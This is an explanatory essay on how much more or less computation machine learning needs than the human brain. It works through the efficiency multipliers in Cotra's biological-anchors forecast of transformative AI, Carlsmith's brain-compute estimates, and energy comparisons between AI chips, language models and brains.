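# How efficient machine learning is compared with the brain, and what that does to brain-based forecasts of transformative AI

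## Why a brain-based forecast needs an efficiency factor

Biological anchors is a method for forecasting when AI will transform the world economy, using the human brain as a reference point. Ajeya Cotra developed it in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. The brain is the only known system that can do everything a human mind does, so an estimate of how much computation it performs gives a rough idea of how much a machine would need to do the same. Cotra uses that figure to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a machine, and then the year when someone could afford it.

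A machine may need more or less computation than a brain for the same performance. Cotra therefore multiplies the estimate of the brain's computation by a factor called the efficiency multiplier. This is the computation a machine needs divided by the estimated computation that biology uses for the same performance. A multiplier of 10 means the machine needs ten times as much computation as the brain.

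Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reports that the full calculation gives roughly an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Those dates now look too late. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) put the current range of opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes Cotra's premises as impressively correct and her conclusion as about twenty years too late. The efficiency multiplier is one of several numbers used to get from those premises to the date.

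### Units and terms

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication of two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs per second. The notation 1e15 means a 1 followed by fifteen zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1e13 and 1e17 are four orders of magnitude apart.

Training a model takes far more computation (training compute) than running it once it is trained (runtime compute). A neural network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, start out random. Training feeds the network one example after another and shifts the parameters a little each time, which Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay summary of Cotra's work, describes as trial and error on a massive scale. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about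 1e10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times more.

Computers can also process information faster than people do, so comparing computation per second of clock time is misleading. Cotra instead compares computation per subjective second, which is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second. A person reads three or four words a second. If a language model runs on a thousand times the brain's FLOP/s but processes three or four thousand words a second, it uses no more computation per subjective second than the human reader.

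Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra has in mind a single trained model, run in many copies, that could speed up economic growth about tenfold.

### From the brain to a training bill

Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 1e15 FLOP/s. She applies the multiplier to get about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second for a transformative model. She then estimates the model's parameter count from the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, which is fairly steady. This gives about 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the synapses in a human brain. The parameter count determines how much training data the model needs, because larger networks need more data.

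One more quantity comes in here, and Cotra calls it her biggest source of uncertainty. The effective horizon length is how much subjective time must pass before a model gets one useful piece of feedback. A model learning to predict the next word finds out at once whether it was right. A model learning to run a research project might have to work for subjective months before anyone could tell whether a change had made it better or worse. Her formula puts the pieces together:

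training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the FLOP per subjective second, H is the horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. The term in brackets is the number of data points. K and α come from theory and from measurements of how the amount of data needed grows with model size.

She tries the formula on a modest goal, a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She supposes it would have to be bigger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, say 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and 3e9 parameters. Getting good at a new game takes a person hours, so she sets the horizon at one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the model needs about 6.5e10 data points, and training it takes roughly 2e25 FLOP. (Her printed formula uses 1e11 for the parameter count, but her answer fits 3e9.) At an optimistic 2020 price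 of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, that would cost $200 million, which she thinks explains why nobody had done it.

The efficiency multiplier matters more than its modest size suggests because it enters the formula twice. A model that needs ten times the computation per subjective second also has about ten times the parameters, and those extra parameters require more training data. With α at 0.8, the computation needed for training grows by a factor of about 60, which Cotra rounds to two orders of magnitude for each order of magnitude in the multiplier.

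She converts training compute into a date by projecting three trends: better algorithms that reduce the computation a task requires, cheaper hardware, and growing willingness to spend, which she caps at 1% of the largest country's GDP.

Biology does not settle what should count as "training" a brain, and Cotra works with six hypotheses about it:

- Under the short-horizon neural network hypothesis, a model on the scale of the brain learns from feedback that arrives within 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds, and the median training requirement is about 1e31 FLOP.
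- Under the medium-horizon version, feedback takes between 17 subjective minutes and about twelve days, and the median rises to 3e34 FLOP.
- Under the long-horizon version, it takes anywhere from twelve days to 32 years, for a median of 1e38 FLOP.
- The genome hypothesis keeps the runtime compute and the long horizons but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5e8, which brings the median down to 3e33 FLOP.
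- The lifetime hypothesis equates training with growing up: a brain at 1e15 FLOP/s for 1e9 seconds, or 32 years, performs 1e24 FLOP, and Cotra's adjustments raise the median to about 1e28.
- The evolution hypothesis counts the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons, about 1e41 FLOP.

According to Epoch AI, she gives the three neural network hypotheses a combined weight of 65%, the genome and evolution hypotheses 10% each, and the lifetime hypothesis 5%. The remaining 10% covers the chance that all six are too low. Every hypothesis except evolution directly uses the brain's FLOP/s. For evolution, she treats the nematode, a tiny worm, as the average ancestor and assumes that about 1e21 animals were alive at any time, each performing 10,000 FLOP/s.

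### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation

The 1e15 figure is based on work by Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's with a background in philosophy, who consulted more than 30 experts. He found it plausible that between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain's abilities. He thought 1e15 was more likely than not to be enough, and gave a less than 10% chance that more than 1e21 is needed. For scale, a V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 at the time, performs up to 1e14 FLOP/s.

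He puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates how much computation it would take to model the brain's cells closely enough to reproduce the brain's performance. Modelling every molecule would take far too much computation. But what happens inside a cell can affect performance only through the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out most of the chemistry.

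The main signal is the spike, a brief electrical pulse. A neuron fires, the spike travels to its synapses (the junctions with other neurons), and at each one it nudges the voltage of the receiving neuron up or down. Carlsmith counts these events and assigns each a cost:

synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike
= (1e14 to 1e15) × (0.1 to 1) × (1 to 100)
= 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s

Carlsmith assumes a lower firing rate than many earlier estimates, some of which used 100 spikes a second. His main reason is that spikes use a lot of energy. According to one metabolic study he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. For each spike, the simplest model needs one FLOP, to add the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. The upper figure of 100 FLOP allows for complications, such as a spike's effect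 rising and fading over some milliseconds, which another researcher budgeted at 40 FLOP.

A model of the brain must then compute whether the receiving neuron fires. This can take as much computation as the synapses do, even though synapses outnumber neurons by three or four orders of magnitude, because a synapse needs computation only when a spike arrives, perhaps once a second or less, whereas a model of the neuron may have to update its voltage a thousand times a second. In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. A bare-bones model that adds up inputs and fires at a threshold needs roughly 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s. The top of Carlsmith's range is roughly enough for the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, which he expects many computational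 neuroscientists to think more detailed than necessary. Across 1e11 neurons, his range also comes to between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s.

The remaining processes are learning and some lesser-known signals, including diffusing chemicals, local electric fields and signals from non-neuronal cells called glia. Carlsmith guesses that learning fits within the same range, though he considers it a significant source of uncertainty. The other signals are mostly slower, less precise or rarer than spikes, and he doubts that they add much to the total.

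The arithmetic behind this range is simple, but the judgement about which details matter is doubtful. Biologists have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans*, with its 302 neurons, since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. One group needed a deep neural network to imitate a single detailed model of a cortical neuron, and scaling that up to the whole brain suggests about 1e21 FLOP/s. But neurons are noisy and often redundant, so modelling each one may be unnecessary. Carlsmith finds the reasons for going below his range stronger than the reasons for going above it. His other methods are looser. One scales up from artificial vision systems, and another starts from the brain's 20 watts of power and the physical minimum energy for erasing a bit, which would allow an idealised computer about 7e21 standard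 FLOP/s.

### What "big enough" leaves open

Carlsmith's budgets are amounts of computation that would be enough to match the brain, not necessarily the smallest amounts that would do. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge in sight is an old one. Counting its bricks shows that, say, 100,000 are enough, but not whether a better design could manage with half. A leaner design than the brain may well exist, because evolution had to build the brain within tight limits on volume and energy, out of slow and unreliable parts, and could never start again from scratch. Paul Christiano, who advised on the project, expected that on at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the best possible and take up most of its resources, which would limit the room for improvement.

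The budgets also assume ample memory, fast enough connections and the right software, which Carlsmith warns may be very hard to create. For Cotra's purpose, the software assumption is the bigger problem. A perfectly written program might match the brain on 1e15 FLOP/s, but nobody knows how to write it. Developers instead have a training process that searches for a program by trial and error, and the program it finds may waste a great deal of computation. Carlsmith treats which systems real training and engineering could find as a separate question and leaves it out of his estimate.

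The efficiency multiplier has to cover both gaps, which have opposite effects. If the brain is far from the most efficient possible design, a machine could need less computation than the brain, and the multiplier could fall below 1. If training finds only very inefficient programs, the multiplier could be well above 1. Cotra's central choice, a factor of 10, implicitly assumes that the second effect is somewhat larger.

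Any measurement of the multiplier is also subject to the uncertainty in Carlsmith's range, because the multiplier is the machine's compute divided by the brain estimate. Suppose a machine matched human performance using 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. Its multiplier would be 10 if the brain estimate were 1e15 FLOP/s, 1,000 if it were 1e13, and 0.1 if it were 1e17.

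## The values the 2020 report chose and its reasons

The factor of 10 applies to only four of the six hypotheses. The three neural network hypotheses and the genome hypothesis start from a rate, the FLOP/s of one brain, and Cotra multiplies that rate by 10. The lifetime and evolution hypotheses start from a total amount of computation, and she adjusts each total separately.

| Hypothesis | Biological starting point | Median adjustment | Uncertainty about the adjustment |
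|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (short, medium and long horizon) | 1e15 FLOP/s | × 10 | about 3 OOM either way |
| Genome | 1e15 FLOP/s and 7.5e8 bytes | × 10 on the FLOP/s, none on the bytes | about 3 OOM either way on each |
| Lifetime | 1e24 FLOP | × 1,000 | about 5 OOM, with a longer tail upwards |
| Evolution | 1e41 FLOP | none | about 5 OOM, with a longer tail downwards |

The hypotheses that use the factor of 10 carry 75% of the weight in the forecast, so it matters far more than the other two adjustments. All these numbers are provisional. Cotra warned in the post releasing the report, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), that her estimates were still changing and that she had not settled many of the inputs.

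### The factor of 10

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Cotra explained the factor of 10 as the net result of two adjustments in opposite directions. A model could transform the economy even if it lacked some human abilities and was somewhat less capable than a person overall. If engineers' designs were as good as evolution's, she thought, this would allow a model ten times smaller than the brain. But engineers' designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than nature's, which she illustrated by comparing cameras with eyes and solar panels with leaves. Making the model a hundred times larger to account for this gives one ten times larger than the brain.

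On this account, the 10 combines a penalty of about 100 for worse design with a tenfold reduction for an easier job. Only the penalty is an efficiency multiplier, because only it compares a machine with a brain at the same performance. In 2020, Cotra was therefore closer to the view that a machine would need about 100 times the brain's computation to do the same work, but that a transformative model could get by with doing less work. Anyone who measures how much computation a machine uses to match human performance should compare the result with 100 as well as with 10.

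Cotra also compared AI systems with animals whose brains perform a similar amount of computation. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives her example of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft. AlphaStar uses about as much computation as a honeybee's brain, and she found the two about equally impressive. The reviewer had no idea what this meant, since bees and AlphaStar do such different things. Cotra made a similar claim about bees and computer vision models, which Eleni Shor later tested on image classification. Equal performance on equal computation would mean a multiplier of about 1, so this evidence is more favourable to machines than the comparisons with cameras and solar panels.

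She also checked the result against the AI models of 2020. If her numbers were right, those models should have been much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, and she saw nothing that obviously contradicted this. The check is loose because there is no common scale for comparing a language model with a mouse. She could use it to catch an error of many orders of magnitude, but hardly to distinguish a multiplier of 10 from one of 100.

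The stated uncertainty is correspondingly wide. With 3 orders of magnitude on either side of the median, a transformative model might use anywhere from a hundredth of the brain's computation to 10,000 times as much, and uncertainty about the brain's own computation widens the range further. Cotra told Filan that her estimate of training compute spanned about 22 orders of magnitude once she had included horizon lengths and data requirements.

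Any error in the factor also carries over to the parameter count. In typical neural networks, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP every time the network processes an input. Cotra expected a model working at human speed to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second, based on how often synapses fire, how fast people read and how quickly they react. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She chose about 30, somewhat above the middle on a logarithmic scale, because smaller models need less data, which gives developers a reason to keep the number of parameters down. She then divided her whole distribution for the model's computation by 30 to get the parameter count.

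The genome hypothesis fixes the parameter count independently of computation, so the multiplier enters the training formula only once, and a tenfold error in it changes the answer only tenfold. Cotra left the genome's 7.5e8 bytes unadjusted for simplicity. She noted that a more careful version would account for how human-designed architectures compare with the genome and what share of the genome relates to the brain.

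Leaving the genome figure unadjusted is optimistic about what engineers can design. A model with so few parameters and 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would perform about 13 million FLOP per parameter per second, against at most 1,000 in the range above. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact. In her video game example, the hypothesis also implied that a model that learned new games as quickly as a person would have cost between $2 million and $3 million to train, instead of $200 million, yet nobody had built one. She considered this substantial evidence against the hypothesis, and responded by keeping its weight low (10%) rather than raising the parameter count.

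All of this describes machine learning in 2020. Cotra expected the penalty to shrink as designs improved, and her forecast accounts for that separately with a trend in algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, John Crox compared her forecast with later data in 2025 and found that she had underestimated the annual growth of effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms).

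### The factor of 1,000 for a human lifetime

The lifetime total of 1e24 FLOP is only about ten times the computation DeepMind used to train AlphaStar. Cotra doubted that training should be compared with a lifetime, but she tried to work out the most plausible version of the idea and gave four reasons for adjusting the total by more than a factor of 10.

The most direct reason is that existing models already needed far more experience than a person gets. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. OpenAI Five, which plays the team game Dota, used about 200 lifetimes of play, and AlphaStar used about 10,000. None of these systems was close to transformative, and Cotra saw no reason to expect larger ones to need much less data.

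Her next reason is that model size enters the training formula twice, so the factor of 10 used for the neural network hypotheses becomes a factor of roughly 100 in total training compute.

Cotra also compared the brain's FLOP/s to the energy an organ uses to keep running, and a lifetime's FLOP to the energy needed to make the organ. A brief survey by Paul Christiano had found human technology about 1 to 3 OOM worse than its natural counterparts in running energy, but 3 to 5 OOM worse in manufacturing cost.

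Finally, evolution gives babies a head start, which may include a sense of what faces look like, how language is structured, where one object ends and another begins, and how objects move. A newly created neural network has none of this knowledge. Researchers might be able to build it in, but finding out how would take trial and error. Without it, the model would need extra computation at the start of training to catch up.

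For these reasons Cotra chose a median shift of 3 OOM, though she says she did so "somewhat arbitrarily". Her own figures could support a larger shift. Multiplying GPT-3's 100 lifetimes of data by a tenfold penalty on computation per subjective second gives 1,000, or 3 OOM, but GPT-3 was far from transformative. The same calculation for AlphaStar gives 5 OOM, and her manufacturing range runs from 3 to 5 OOM.

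However, the first two reasons overlap because both concern how much data a model needs, so adding them together would partly double-count. There is also a limit to how large the shift can sensibly be, because Cotra was asking what would follow if a human lifetime were the best guide to training compute. A shift of 7 OOM would bring the estimate to 1e31 FLOP, the median of the short-horizon neural network hypothesis, and the estimate would no longer be based on a human lifetime in any useful sense.

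She sets a standard deviation of about 5 OOM around the median, based on her beliefs about algorithmic progress, and skews the curve to the right. She thinks there is an even chance that 1,000 times a lifetime's computation or less would be enough, but if it is not, the requirement could be much larger. One standard deviation above the median is 1e32 FLOP.

Cotra saw two ways the hypothesis could come true, and she thought both unlikely. In one, a transformative model needs only 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per subjective second and learns from feedback that arrives within 1 to 10 seconds. The model would then use between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the brain's compute to run, and she thought other technologies gave no reason to expect machines to beat nature by so much. In the other, the model is as large as she expected, but within two to five years researchers find a way to train it on far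 less data than the trends suggest. She knew of no plausible way to do that.

### The cut for computation that was already affordable

A distribution this wide puts substantial probability on amounts of computation companies could already buy in 2020. Training AlphaStar took about 1e23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. Cotra reasoned that if that much computation, or a few hundred times more, were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already, or at least built models with a huge economic effect. She likened this to the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that investors do not leave obvious profits unclaimed. Taken at face value, the lifetime hypothesis implied that AI companies were radically underpriced and that annual economic growth might jump from about 3% to about 30% with no stage in between.

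She therefore cut off the low end of every distribution. She gave requirements below 1e23 FLOP a probability of about zero. Between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP, the fraction of the original probability she kept rose linearly with the logarithm of the requirement, so a requirement of 1e25 would keep about half. She left probabilities above 1e27 unchanged, then rescaled each distribution so that its probabilities again added up to 100%.

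The cut removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution, about 10% of the short-horizon one, and less than 5% of each of the others. It raised the median of the lifetime hypothesis from about 1e27 to about 1e28 FLOP. The final estimate is therefore 10,000 times the lifetime figure, although Cotra's argument about machines and people supports a factor of only 1,000. The remaining factor of ten comes from what companies had failed to do by 2020. Epoch AI's summary of the report presents 1e27 as the figure that the brain's FLOP/s alone suggests, but that number already includes the factor of 1,000.

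Cotra also gave a hypothesis less credence the more of its probability she cut, following the usual logic of updating on evidence. If a hypothesis placed 30% of its probability on outcomes that now look impossible, it deserves about 30% less credence relative to a hypothesis that placed none there. She describes the reduction for the lifetime hypothesis as almost a factor of 2, although the 30% cut alone would divide its credence by only about 1.4. She gave the hypothesis a final weight of 5%, both for this reason and because machines needed so many more examples than people.

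The argument is strongest at the bottom of the range, where developers had already trained models. Further up, it relies on what companies believed. Nobody had used 1e26 FLOP to train a model, and Cotra took this as a sign that nobody expected it to be profitable. Companies can be wrong about that, so it makes sense for the cut to weaken as the numbers rise. Later training runs provided more direct evidence. Epoch AI notes that by 2022 Google had trained its language model PaLM with about 2.5e24 FLOP. That is more than a human brain performs in 32 years on Cotra's central estimate, and PaLM did not transform the economy. A multiplier of 1 on the lifetime figure was therefore too low for the methods Google used.

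### No shift for evolution

For the evolution hypothesis, Cotra kept the median at the biological figure of 1e41 FLOP, giving about even odds that the computation of all those animals, or less, would be enough. The spread is again about 5 OOM, but the curve is skewed to the left, so the probability declines slowly toward far smaller amounts.

She thought engineers could do better than natural selection. The number of animals alive at any time depends on how many their environment can feed, not on how many would produce intelligence with the least computation. A designer could probably manage with far fewer. Natural selection also works with a noisy signal, because an animal with a slightly better brain may still starve in a drought or be killed by a predator. Researchers could build environments that test, with much less noise, the abilities they want.

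Progress in AI also suggested that machine learning is more efficient than evolution. Cotra estimated that training AlphaStar took less computation than one second of evolutionary history. If machine learning were no better than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which biologists believe were tiny jellyfish-like creatures.

She still left the median where it was, partly to keep the report simple and partly because she had spent the least time on this hypothesis. Her estimate of evolution's computation might also have been too low. It leaves out whatever came before true neurons, and for ancestors with only a handful of neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. She called keeping the median "an easy fudge" to make up for this. Some machine learning researchers would also say that a transformative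 model needs more computation than evolution used, and she thought this hypothesis should leave room for that view.

Cotra's remaining reason for not reducing the evolution estimate by several orders of magnitude is that this would have put it below the long-horizon neural network hypothesis, whose median of 1e38 FLOP is only 3 orders of magnitude lower. She found that odd, because the evolution hypothesis is supposed to describe a world in which training methods work less well than the gradual parameter adjustments of current machine learning.

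### Whether the adjustments are consistent

The three factors measure different things, so they need not be equal. The factor of 10 compares a running model with a running brain, the factor of 1,000 compares training a model with raising a child, and the factor of 1 compares training a model with all of natural selection.

Most of the reasons for penalising machines when comparing them with a human lifetime also do not apply when comparing them with evolution. The evolutionary total already includes the computation that gave babies their inborn knowledge. It also includes the experience of about 1e21 animals at any moment, so the objection that it allows too little data does not apply. Cotra does not calculate the total from the size of a model, so model size cannot be counted twice.

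The manufacturing analogy fails too, since natural selection is more like designing a product than making one. When Filan asked how nature could outdo intelligent engineers, Cotra answered that a tiny fraction of humanity had worked on cameras for a hundred years, while evolution had billions of years to work on eyes. This explains why cameras are still worse than eyes. It also suggests that engineers improve a design much more in a year than natural selection does. If so, the estimate of 1e41 FLOP is too high.

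So there are good reasons to treat evolution differently from a lifetime, but they support lowering the evolutionary figure. Cotra raised the lifetime figure for specific reasons but declined to lower the evolutionary one, though she had specific reasons for that too. If she had lowered the evolutionary median by as much as she raised the lifetime one, it would have been 1e38 FLOP, the same as the median for the long-horizon neural network hypothesis. The left skew of the evolutionary distribution partly makes up for this by giving smaller amounts of compute a substantial probability.

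The lifetime and evolution hypotheses also differ in how she calculated them. For the lifetime hypothesis, she multiplied the brain's FLOP/s by the length of a lifetime and then applied the skewed factor, which has a median of 1,000. For evolution, she first applied the general distribution for how much better or worse machine learning architectures are than brains, which she also used for the neural network hypotheses, and then applied a skewed factor. The evolution estimate therefore includes two layers of uncertainty about the efficiency of machine learning, while the lifetime estimate includes only one. The general distribution has a median of 10, which should have pushed the evolutionary median towards 1e42, but she reports about 1e41, the figure her biological inputs give without any adjustment.

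The lifetime shift and the missing evolution shift both raise the estimate of the compute that transformative AI needs, which favours a later date. Leaving the genome unadjusted lowers the estimate, because it assumes that engineers can describe a brain-like system as compactly as DNA does.

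## Separating hardware, algorithm, data and architecture

People who call the brain more efficient than a machine may mean that it uses less energy, performs less computation or needs less experience. Cotra's adjustments concern computation and experience, but many published comparisons concern energy. One identity connects all three:

energy to learn a skill = (joules per FLOP) × (FLOP per unit of experience) × (units of experience)

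Joules per FLOP is a property of the hardware. FLOP per unit of experience is how much arithmetic the learner does for each word it reads or second it plays, which depends on its algorithm and architecture. The number of units of experience is the amount of data. A learner that needs little data has high sample efficiency, and one that needs little total computation has high compute efficiency.

A machine can beat the brain on one term and lose badly on another. AlphaStar needed about 10,000 lifetimes of play, but only about a tenth of the computation that a brain performs in 32 years. It therefore did about 100,000 times less computation than a brain for each unit of experience. (A person also learns a great deal besides StarCraft in 32 years, so the two did not reach equal skill.)

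The efficiency multiplier covers both the FLOP used per unit of experience and the amount of experience. Cotra's factor of 10 in the neural network hypotheses and her factor of 1,000 for a human lifetime each affect both quantities. Joules per FLOP is not part of the multiplier and affects the forecast only through the price of hardware.

### A chip compared with a brain

Paul Christiano worked out the hardware term for the V100 graphics chip. He credited the brain with 1,000 TFLOP/s (1e15 FLOP/s) on 20 watts, and the V100 with 50 TFLOP/s, about half its peak speed, on 300 watts. A watt is one joule per second, so dividing FLOP/s by watts gives FLOP per joule:

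brain: 1e15 / 20 = 5e13 FLOP per joule

V100: 5e13 / 300 = 1.7e11 FLOP per joule

On these figures the brain is 300 times more efficient, a gap of about 2.5 orders of magnitude. Christiano attributed only about 1.5 of these to silicon itself, and the other one to the way the chip organises its computation, which makes it easier to program. The V100 does a lot of communication for each FLOP, and he thought a chip could do almost ten times as much arithmetic for the same communication and still simulate something like a brain. The V100 also uses 16-bit numbers, though 8 bits probably suit the brain's operations better, and he counted this as a further factor of 4. He also considered 1,000 TFLOP/s a high estimate for the brain, which might perform as little as 100 TFLOP/s.

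Newer chips have closed much of the gap. NVIDIA publishes figures for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin chips, and dividing its computing speeds by 100 megawatts gives the following:

| Hardware and precision | FLOP per joule | Brain's advantage, at 1e15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| V100, 16-bit | 1.7e11 | 300 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 1.6e12 | 31 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 7e12 | 7 |
| Rubin, 4-bit, training | 1.4e13 | 3.6 |
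| Rubin, 4-bit, running trained models | 2e13 | 2.5 |

The comparison of speeds favours Rubin, because its figures are peaks and Christiano used a more cautious figure for the V100. The comparison of power favours the V100, because the 100 megawatts is the budget for a whole data centre and his 300 watts covers one chip.

All these ratios depend on the estimate of the brain's computation. At the bottom of Carlsmith's range, 1e13 FLOP/s, Rubin would already be three times as efficient as the brain at 16 bits. At the top, 1e17, the brain would be about 3,000 times as efficient as Rubin. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, similarly estimated the brain's efficiency at 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule, based on the number of synapses and an average of 0.7 spikes per second. Most of the 170 AI chips in the survey he used fell below that range, and he thought the gap might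 disappear over the next decade. Rubin's 8-bit and 4-bit figures are already inside the range.

An error in the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s does not affect the estimate of its total energy use. If the brain performs ten times more FLOP/s than estimated, it gets ten times more FLOP from each joule, but it also uses ten times more FLOP for each unit of experience. Physiologists can measure the brain's 20 watts without knowing what a neuron computes. Energy comparisons are therefore more reliable than FLOP comparisons, but calculating the efficiency multiplier from them still requires assuming a figure for the brain's FLOP/s.

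The 300-fold hardware gap also matters less to the forecast than it might seem, because electricity is a small part of the price of computation. At Cotra's optimistic 2020 price, a dollar bought 1e17 FLOP. A V100 would use about 0.17 kilowatt-hours to perform them, which costs less than one cent at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The rest of the dollar paid for the chip and everything around it. A chip as energy-efficient as the brain would have made training less than 1% cheaper unless it was also cheaper to build.

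### Energy per word and per task

The brain looks best when people compare watts. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, call brains by far the most energy-efficient computing devices known, and note that a human brain uses over a million times less power than the largest supercomputer. But watts measure how fast a device uses energy, however much or little work it does. What a task costs also depends on how long it takes and how many other tasks share the machine:

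energy per task = power × time per task / number of tasks running at once

Olin-Ammentorp applied this to language. People speak about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. He counted the brain's whole power, including the power used for vision and running the body, because a speaker cannot switch those off. He used public measurements of 12 language models and assumed two tokens per word. The models used less energy per word than people did.

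That result depends heavily on how busy the machine is. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured a whole server with two graphics chips running the language model Qwen3.8-27B. When 16 requests arrived every second, the server drew 1,375 watts, 69 times the power of one brain, and produced 1,494 tokens a second. About 220 people speaking at once would produce as many words, but their brains would use about 4,400 watts, so the server used only a third as much energy per word. At one request per second, it used 5.9 joules per word, almost exactly as much as a person speaking. When the same model worked alone as a coding agent, writing code and running tests one step at a time, it used 58 joules per token, or about 117 per word, nearly 20 times the human figure.

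Energy per token can also mislead, because a model may need many tokens to finish a task. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) found that a response to a reasoning problem took on average 25 times more energy than a conversational one. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), tokens per attempt varied 6- to 14-fold between configurations and energy per token varied 3- to 10-fold, so neither alone was enough to estimate the total energy. The coding agent that Luo and colleagues measured used about 3 million joules per task. A brain would take more than 41 hours to use that much, so the brain of a programmer who solved the problem in a day would use less energy, although the server needed only about 35 minutes.

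*TokWatt* (Bahi 2026) collects 134 published estimates of the energy AI systems use. A short chat answer typically uses 0.34 watt-hours, enough to run a brain for about a minute, which is roughly how long a person needs to say the same thing aloud. An answer with extended reasoning uses 4.7 watt-hours, or 14 minutes of brain time. A task given to an AI agent uses about 150 watt-hours, or seven and a half hours of brain time, but that figure comes from one analyst's usage logs and could be between 60 and 290 watt-hours.

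*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison, using professional work. It tested five openly available models on 220 tasks from 44 occupations and measured the energy of every attempt, including failures. An AI judge decided whether each result was at least as good as a human expert's. GLM 5.2, which produced the most valuable work, saved 3.8 hours of expert time per million joules, while Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, saved about 10.7. A brain runs for 13.9 hours on a million joules, which made it about 3.6 times as energy-efficient as GLM 5.2 and 1.3 times as efficient as Gemma 4 31B. GLM 5.2's savings also varied with the type of work, and were 7.3 hours per million joules on software development but only 1.5 on legal tasks.

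Gaps this small depend on what one counts. A working laptop draws about 30 watts, more than the brain of the expert using it, and a whole human body uses about 100. Counting the body, a person works only 2.8 hours on a million joules, and GLM 5.2 is more efficient. Leaving out data-centre cooling, as Zeinali and colleagues did, favours the models. Slower experts also make the brain look less efficient. *GDPval* (2025), which introduced the tasks, gives a median completion time of 5 hours and a mean of 9.5. The AI judge is another weakness, since it agreed with human experts in only 23 of 32 comparisons.

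A model and a brain can use roughly equal energy even when the model does far less computation on far less efficient hardware. Qwen3.8-27B performs about 54 billion FLOP per token if it uses each of its 27 billion parameters once, for one multiplication and one addition. That is 1.1e11 FLOP per word, compared with 3e14 for a speaker's brain in the 0.3 seconds it takes to say a word. Excluding the computation spent reading the prompt, the model therefore used about 2,800 times less computation per word than the brain, while the busy server used about 850 times more energy per FLOP. This does not mean the efficiency multiplier is 1/2,800, because the model cannot do everything a human brain does.

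The brain keeps a large energy advantage in learning. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) puts this advantage at orders of magnitude over a lifetime. Olin-Ammentorp estimated that a person's whole body uses about as much energy in 25 years as it takes to train a model with 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP would have taken 6e11 joules on V100s, 30 times what a brain uses in 32 years. AlphaStar used less total computation than the brain, but 300 times more energy per FLOP. It also used 100,000 times fewer FLOP per unit of experience and 10,000 times more experience, and the identity multiplies these three factors to give 30. However, a developer can spread the training energy over many copies of the trained model, while every person has to learn from the beginning.

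### What a FLOP count leaves out

Carlsmith called his focus on FLOP/s a key limitation of his analysis, because arithmetic units sit idle when a computer cannot store the information they need or deliver it in time.

FLOP counts leave out numerical precision. An operation on two 4-bit numbers counts as one FLOP, as does an operation on two 16-bit numbers, though the 16-bit operation takes more circuitry and energy. A specification table published by Wccftech, a hardware news site, lists one Rubin chip at 4e15 FLOP/s for training at 16 bits and 3.5e16 at 4 bits. The strength of a synapse carries about 4.7 bits of information, according to a study that Olin-Ammentorp cites, so the 4-bit figure may be the fairer comparison with the brain, but only if the network still performs as well at that precision.

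Memory changes the comparison more. At 4.7 bits each, the brain's synapses store between 59 and 590 terabytes. A Rubin chip holds 288 gigabytes. On Carlsmith's central estimate, one chip at 16-bit precision performs as much computation as four brains, but storing what one brain's synapses hold would take between 200 and 2,000 chips.

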